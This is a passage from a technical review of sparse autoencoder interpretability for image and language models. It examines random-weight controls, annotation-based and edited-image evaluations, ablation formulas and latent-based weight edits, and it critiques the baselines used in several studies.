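The SAE might also find structure that the image model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights in each matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the resulting activations.

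To score each latent, a language model described it from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other examples also activated it. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights were similar. When the researchers replaced the word representations fed into the trained model with random noise, the scores fell to near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in smaller models.

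Part of the explanation may be that random networks preserve sparse structure in their input. If an input x is a sum of a few directions from a large set D, we can write it as x = Dz, where z is a sparse code. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the sparse code, so an SAE may be able to recover z even though W is random. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but leave open which effect matters more.

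However, latents in random models each tended to respond to one or a few words, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract things. The usual scores did not reflect this difference. The researchers don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks, and they cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure when the network was trained.

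To run the same test on images, we could replace DINOv2's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and train the same kind of SAE on its class tokens for the same ImageNet pictures. We would then recount the category latents at layer 36 and again compare the class mean codes with WordNet. Repeating the test with DINOv2's initial weights would also be useful, because the size of the weights affected the results for Pythia. Feeding noise into the trained model would provide a lower baseline.

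An untrained image model might well produce some latents that seem meaningful. Photographs of whales and sharks contain more blue water than most others, and a random network could preserve that difference in colour. It would help to measure how well an image's average colour predicts each latent's activity, much as counting different words helped identify the simpler latents in random language models. If the random network had almost no category latents, we could credit DINOv2's training with most of the 90. If it had 60, most of the 90 might reflect the images or the architecture.

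### Labels fixed in advance

A researcher who names a latent after looking at its top images can often find something the images have in common. Klotz and colleagues avoid this problem by using annotations that other people made for other purposes. CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, has labels for 312 attributes, such as crown colour and bill shape. COCO has labels for 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes, often with several in one picture. The team trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the class tokens that CLIP and DINOv2 produce for these images.

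A latent that matches "striped breast" might instead respond to something else striped birds share, such as their habitat. The team's pairs of synthetic images help rule this out. For birds, an image generator changed one attribute and kept the pose and background. For everyday scenes, it removed one kind of object. After automatic and manual checks, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained. In a blind recheck, reviewers rejected 10.7% of a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic check.

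The score from these pairs measures how often the matched latents switch on or off as they should. Suppose we edit ten pictures of birds to change a solid breast to a striped one. At least one latent matched to "striped" is active on two of the pictures before the edit and eight after it, an average change of 0.6. For "solid", the number falls from nine to four, an average change of −0.5. The score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a possible 2. For the scenes, where objects are only removed, the maximum is 1.

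An untrained SAE on the same CLIP activations scored near zero on this test, as did random latent values. The untrained SAE also matched the annotations much less well than trained SAEs did. Unlike in the Pythia control, CLIP is trained here and only the SAE is random, so the results show that training the SAE matters but don't test whether training CLIP does.

Some popular measures failed the same check. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all latents, barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones or from random values. It may still be useful for comparing individual latents, and Grandien and colleagues used it to decide whether child latents were more specific than their parents, but their results would be more convincing with an untrained SAE as a baseline. A measure of how well the codes preserve neighbourhoods in the original activations was higher for the untrained SAE.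 An untrained SAE might therefore also give similar codes to similar classes, because it preserves relations already in the activations.

Changing the SAE's type and width affected the results considerably. On CLIP activations for birds, the chance-corrected match with the annotations was best at 512 latents for BatchTopK, 256 for Matryoshka and 2,048 for TopK. Larger SAEs tended to match labels better but respond worse to edits. This was clearest with TopK, whose score on edited pictures peaked at a small width and then fell sharply. The decline was milder for DINOv2. Overfitting may explain some of the poor results for wide SAEs, because reconstruction of test images of birds got worse with width for BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

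How well latents matched the annotations also did not always predict how they responded to edits. Across the SAEs trained on CLIP, the two scores were positively correlated for birds. For everyday scenes, the correlation was near zero when groups of latents were matched to each object and negative for single latents. On average, the group matched to an unedited attribute still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The rate for birds is high enough to matter when interpreting a single latent, although Klotz and colleagues regard these rates as low.

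Linear classifiers on the raw activations matched the annotations much better than the SAEs did. The classifiers were trained on the labels, so their results are an upper bound. Still, the gap shows that the activations contain information about attributes that the SAEs didn't isolate in one latent or a small group of latents.

These results also show why class labels alone are a poor guide to what a latent means. Suppose a latent is active on all birds with striped breasts and on nothing else, and these birds belong to 20 equally common species. Its F1 for any one species is low, about 0.10, like that of a dog latent scored against a single breed. If the species are scattered over the bird branch of WordNet, its ontological coverage is also low. Judged by class labels, the latent seems to respond to an arbitrary mixture of birds, but its F1 for the label "striped breast" would be 1. Some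 of the DINOv2 latents that were active on many dissimilar classes may be of this kind.

A latent can also match a label well while responding to something else. One latent was the best match for "sports ball" in COCO, but its four top pictures were all of tennis, and one had no visible ball. In a dataset with a class for tennis balls, such a latent could get a high F1 while responding to the court or the racket. Another group of latents matched "orange upperparts" but responded to orange birds whether the colour was on their upper or lower parts. Finer labels or edited pictures can expose such mistakes.

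Attribute labels have limits too. Some birds in CUB with clearly striped breasts lack the label, which lowers the score of a latent that responds correctly. Very few birds in the dataset have purple underparts, and the SAE had no good latent for that attribute.

We could use the same kind of editing to test the category claim directly. If we replaced a corgi with a husky and kept the rest of the picture, a corgi latent should switch off and a dog latent should stay on. If we replaced the corgi with a cat of similar size and colour, the dog latent should switch off too. A latent that stayed on for the cat might represent furry animals, and one that stayed on after we removed the animal would probably represent the background.

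## Does the classifier use the class-related latents?

If a latent is active on images of corgis, the activation contains information about corgis, but the classifier may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers remove the latent (an *ablation*) or change its strength and check whether the class scores change.

### What removing a latent does to the scores

Suppose an SAE reads the pooled activation x of a ResNet, so only the output layer comes after it. The score of class k is w_k · x plus a bias, where w_k is the vector of weights for that class. Latent j contributes its value z_j times its decoder direction d_j. If we subtract this contribution from x and leave the rest alone, including the SAE's reconstruction error, we get:

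```
change in score of class k = −z_j × (w_k · d_j)
```

A heatmap shows only the activation z_j. The dot product of the latent's direction with the classifier's weights for a class can be near zero even when the latent is strongly active on that class. For example, if a grass latent's direction is orthogonal to the golf-ball weights, removing the latent leaves the golf-ball score unchanged, even if golf balls often lie on grass.

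Here is an invented dog latent with a value of 4 on a picture of a corgi:

| Class | Dot product | Change in score | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi | 0.5 | −2 | 8 → 6 |
| Terrier | 0.4 | −1.6 | 7 → 5.4 |
| Truck | −0.1 | +0.4 | 1 → 1.4 |

The effects are grouped semantically, since the scores for both dogs fall and the truck's score rises slightly. But the prediction is still "corgi", so accuracy alone would not reveal these effects. The corgi's probability falls only from 73% to 64%, because softmax depends on the differences between scores and the corgi's lead over the terrier shrinks by just 0.4. A latent can therefore matter a lot for telling dogs from trucks while barely helping the classifier tell one dog breed from another.

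The formula is exact for a linear output layer. For earlier layers, we can approximate it by replacing w_k with the gradient of the score, which measures how the score responds to small changes in the activation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested this approximation in language models in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* When an ablation had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe, which fits the model's output to a latent's natural activity, was right in only 17–35%. The probe probably scored below chance because it used only the last position in the text, and so predicted no change for latents that were active elsewhere.

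In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent most strongly associated with the task hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 35% to 40%. They chose the example after seeing their results, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

### Latents that restate the output weights

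Near the output, a class-specific latent may mostly duplicate the classifier's weights. The output layer already has one direction per class, and neural collapse aligns the class means with those directions. If an SAE learns a church latent from these activations, the latent's decoder direction will probably be close to the church weights. Removing the latent then lowers the church score almost by construction, so the test shows only that the SAE recovered a direction we could have read from the output layer.

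We can check whether a latent nearly copies a class's weights by calculating the cosine between the latent's decoder direction and each class's weight vector. We should first subtract the average weight vector over all classes, because a part that every class shares changes all the scores equally and doesn't affect the prediction. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, so a cosine of 0.9 would mean that the latent's direction is nearly a copy of that class's weights.

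The same problem affects the semantic grouping in the table above. Filus and Żarski found that classifiers have similar output weights for related classes, so a corgi latent that points along the corgi weights will tend to have a higher dot product with the terrier weights than with the truck weights, whatever the SAE has learned. A fair baseline would use the corgi weights in place of the decoder direction.

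### Editing the weights of a classifier

Flovik used latents to edit the output layer permanently. If d_i is the i-th number in the chosen latent's decoder direction, the edit changes the i-th weight of every class k:

```
suppress:  w'_ki = w_ki × max(0, 1 − α|d_i|)
enhance:   w'_ki = w_ki × (1 + α|d_i|)
```

The number α sets the strength. Suppose a picture has the activation (2, 1, 2) and the church latent has the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). With α = 0.5, the three weights of each class shrink to 60%, 70% and 100% of their size:

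| Class | Weights before | Score | Weights after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | (4, 2, −1) | 8 | (2.4, 1.4, −1) | 4.2 |
| Golf ball | (0, 1, 2) | 5 | (0, 0.7, 2) | 4.7 |

In Flovik's experiment, the fine-tuned ResNet-18 classified a real image containing both a church and a golf ball as a church. Suppressing the church latent or enhancing the golf-ball latent changed the prediction to golf ball. On the Imagenette test set, suppressing the church latent reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and had little effect on other classes. Enhancing the golf-ball latent left golf-ball accuracy near 100%, where it already was, so that test provides little evidence.

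The fine-tuned ViT gave similar results. On CIFAR-100, suppressing the latent for aquarium fish also reduced accuracy on that class, but strong edits harmed other classes more than they did on Imagenette.

The rule for these edits doesn't include the latent's value on the picture, so they are not ablations in the sense of the formula above. Each edit weakens every use of the channels in which the latent's direction is large, including uses unrelated to the latent. Suppressing the church latent can therefore lower the church score even on a picture where the latent is inactive.

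Flovik compared the method with two others, which also reduced church accuracy to near zero with few side effects. One was activation steering, which adds a fixed multiple of the latent's decoder direction to every picture's activation. With a linear output layer, this changes each class's score by an amount that is the same for every picture, so it is equivalent to changing the class biases. A low enough church bias would stop the network from classifying anything as a church. So the success of steering shows that the latent's direction is better aligned with the church weights than with those of other classes, but not that the classifier relies on the latent's activity.

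The other comparison used an adapted version of ROME, a method for editing facts in language models. It takes the activation of a single church picture and changes the output weights so that this activation gets a church score of −10. Other church pictures have similar activations, so their scores fall too. This method uses no SAE, so being able to switch off a class is weak evidence that the SAE has found something special.

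### The suppression threshold

Flovik also measured how strong an edit has to be. The *critical suppression threshold* is the value of α at which the class score, without its bias, reaches zero. As long as no weight has shrunk to zero, it is:

```
α_crit = score / (sum over i of |d_i| × w_ki × x_i)
```

For the church in the example, this is 8 / 7.6, or about 1.05. The prediction changes much earlier, at α = 0.43, because the church score only has to fall below the golf-ball score. For ResNet-18, the formula agreed fairly well with a numerical calculation and with the value of α at which accuracy fell to 50%. For the ViT, it gave values that were much too low, because some weights had usually reached zero before α reached the threshold.

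Thresholds differed between classes, and Flovik treats a low one as a sign that a class depends heavily on its dominant latent. But the SAE code in his paper doesn't fix the length of the decoder directions, and doubling a direction's length halves the threshold. A class could therefore seem more dependent on its latent just because that latent's direction is longer. Scaling all directions to length 1 before the edit would fix this. His ten SAE runs gave similar curves, which makes random differences in length less of a worry but doesn't address systematic ones.

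### The tower latent

The latent that was often active on both churches and tower-shaped petrol pumps is more informative, because it isn't specific to one class. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, and enhancing it improved accuracy on petrol pumps. Flovik suggests that the network depends on the tower shape to recognise some older, column-like pumps, whereas it can also recognise churches by steeples, stained glass and other features.

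The classes share a visual feature rather than a semantic one, and the classifier seems to use it, at least for petrol pumps. The edits also show that when two classes share a latent in a heatmap, the classifier may rely on it more for one class than for the other. They don't show whether a classifier with many dog breeds among its classes would use a latent for dogs.

As a side effect of the edits, accuracy on chain saws rose slightly when the tower latent was suppressed and fell slightly when it was enhanced. Flovik concludes that the latent inhibits the chain-saw class, probably because of a spurious correlation. In the ablation formula, this would mean a negative dot product, like the truck's. A simpler possibility is that the network had mistaken a few chain saws for petrol pumps, and lowering the petrol-pump score corrected those mistakes without changing the chain-saw score. The class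 scores would show which explanation is right, since accuracy could change for either reason.

Latents can matter to a class without marking the object. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which studies an SAE trained on DINOv2, reports that classification uses "Elsewhere" concepts, which support a class by learned negation. A search limited to latents that mark the object would miss these.

### Removing latents from an aircraft classifier

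Sharma ran true ablations on a ConvNeXt that identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The SAE had 8,192 latents and explained 99.8% of the variance in the activations at individual image positions. To measure a latent's class selectivity, Sharma took the 50 test patches that activated it most strongly and calculated the share from the most common aircraft family and the entropy of the family labels. The share resembles precision and doesn't show how many pictures of the family activate the latent. One picture can also supply several of the 50 patches, so a share of 100% may come from only a few pictures.

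Sharma then picked eight interpretable latents and tested each on its 50 top patches in two ways. The image-space test blurred either the patch itself or a 3×3 block of patches around it. The latent-space test set the latent to zero, at its strongest position or at all 49 positions, and compared the result with an unedited SAE reconstruction so that reconstruction errors wouldn't count. The table shows results for the 3×3 blur and for removal at all positions, with drops in the score of the correct family:

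| Latent | Most common family | Drop after blur | Predictions changed by blur | Drop after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings | A330, 36% | 5.85 | 54% | 0.01 |
| Old warplane cockpits | DHC-1, 78% | 4.77 | 38% | 0.08 |
| Airliner windows | Boeing 737, 78% | 3.93 | 12% | 0.07 |
| Business-jet windows | Gulfstream, 90% | 4.22 | 16% | 0.04 |
| Biplane struts | DH-82, 98% | 2.69 | 6% | 0.12 |
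| Rear landing gear | Boeing 737, 100% | 4.30 | 4% | 0.07 |
| Landing-gear strut | Dash 8, 100% | 5.64 | 24% | 0.15 |
| Wing and engine area | Boeing 747, 100% | 4.63 | 22% | 0.24 |

On average, the blur lowered the score by 4.50, compared with 1.07 for a random block in the same picture. It changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for the random block. The regions that activate these latents matter to the classifier, although some of the random blocks may have contained mostly sky. A random block elsewhere on the aircraft would be a stricter control.

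Removing the latent at all positions lowered the score by only 0.098 on average, about 2% of the blur's effect, and never changed a prediction. The difference was largest for the flap-track latent, where blurring changed more than half of the predictions but removing the latent had almost no effect. A latent can therefore point to an important part of the picture while contributing very little to the prediction.

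The lack of changed predictions is unsurprising, since a drop of 4.50 changed only 22% of them and a drop of 0.098 could hardly have changed any. Sharma suggests that the evidence for each family is spread over many latents and positions. Removing a latent only at its strongest position lowered the score by 0.007, a fourteenth of the effect of removing it everywhere, so the evidence was at least spread over positions. It is hard to judge whether it was also spread over unusually many latents, because the study doesn't report the SAE's L0.

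Earlier work on single neurons had similar problems. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) measured class selectivity as (a − b) / (a + b), where a is the neuron's highest class mean and b is its average over all other classes. A unit equally active on all 118 ImageNet dog classes and silent elsewhere would score 0.79, so the index doesn't distinguish selectivity for one breed from selectivity for dogs in general very well. The study found that selectivity was a poor predictor of a neuron's importance to overall accuracy. In response, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported that selectivity was a reasonably good predictor of how much ablating a neuron reduces accuracy on specific classes. In the aircraft table, the most selective latents also tend to have the larger effects, but eight hand-picked latents are too few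 to show a trend.

Redundancy makes single ablations hard to interpret, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. If five latents carry the same evidence, removing any one of them may do little. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) zeroed the most active latents of an SAE on CLIP together, and zero-shot accuracy (accuracy at matching pictures to class names without further training) fell sharply. But these latents also make up much of the activation, so we would expect removing them to do damage even if they had no special connection with classes.

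### Changing one attribute of a bird

For bird classification, Stevens and colleagues edited the latents of an SAE trained on patch vectors from layer 11 of CLIP, a 12-layer vision transformer. A separate linear classifier, which identified 200 species with 79.9% accuracy, read CLIP's final class token. An edit to the patches could affect the prediction only through the last layer, so these latents are less likely to be copies of the output weights.

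They selected part of a picture, found a latent that was active there, and suppressed it:

| Bird | Suppressed latent | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In every case the new species lacks the suppressed attribute, as we would expect if the latent represents that attribute and the classifier uses it. These latents represent visual traits that several species share, not classes or branches of WordNet.

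Another explanation is that the new species was already ranked second. The first three replacements belong to the same biological family as the original bird, so almost any loss of evidence might have led to the same prediction. One could test this by suppressing an equally strong latent for something else, such as the beak, and checking whether the prediction changes in the same way.

For segmentation, the task of labelling each region of a picture, they used DINOv2 and a linear classifier that labels individual patches. Suppressing a sand latent throughout a beach picture changed the labels of the sand patches to "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels of other patches stayed much the same. Suppressing a car latent in a street scene removed the labels for all the cars and a van. This suggests that the latent covers more than one kind of vehicle, though the van may also have been affected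 because it looks like a car.

Stevens and colleagues take the lack of change elsewhere as a sign that the latents work almost independently. If suppressing a latent means setting it to zero, part of that lack of change is automatic, because the edit doesn't directly affect patches where the latent was already zero. The examples also came from an interactive tool for exploring individual pictures, and the researchers don't report how often such edits succeed.

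### Comparing the designs

| Study | What it establishes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flovik | An edit based on a latent can switch off one class across a whole test set | The edit also weakens other uses of the same channels, and there is no random-latent control |
| Sharma | Regions that activate the latents matter, but each latent alone has a small effect | Eight hand-picked latents, and a weak random-latent control |
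| Stevens and colleagues | Suppressing an attribute can change a prediction in a sensible direction | Selected examples, with no success rate |

All three need a comparison with random latents of equal size. Sharma removed random latents and found an average effect of 0.000 on the score, but most latents are already zero on any given patch, so removing them there changes nothing. A fair control would choose latents that are active on the same pictures and whose contributions z_j d_j have the same length.

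Another baseline is to remove a random vector of the same length as the latent's contribution. In the first example, if the dog latent's direction and the corgi weights both have length 1, removing a random vector of length 4 from a 512-number activation would typically change the corgi score by about 0.18. Removing the dog latent's contribution changes it by 2.

To test whether classifiers use latents for broader categories, we would have to measure each latent's effect on all classes. With a ResNet trained on ImageNet, we could calculate −z_j × (w_k · d_j) for each latent and all 1,000 classes, list the classes whose scores fall furthest relative to the average, and compute the ontological coverage of that list. Shuffling the class names would give the coverage expected by chance, and repeating the calculation with the output weights in place of decoder directions would show whether the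 SAE adds anything. DINOv2 doesn't produce class scores, so to test its whale latent we would first have to train a classifier on top of the model, and the result would depend partly on that classifier.
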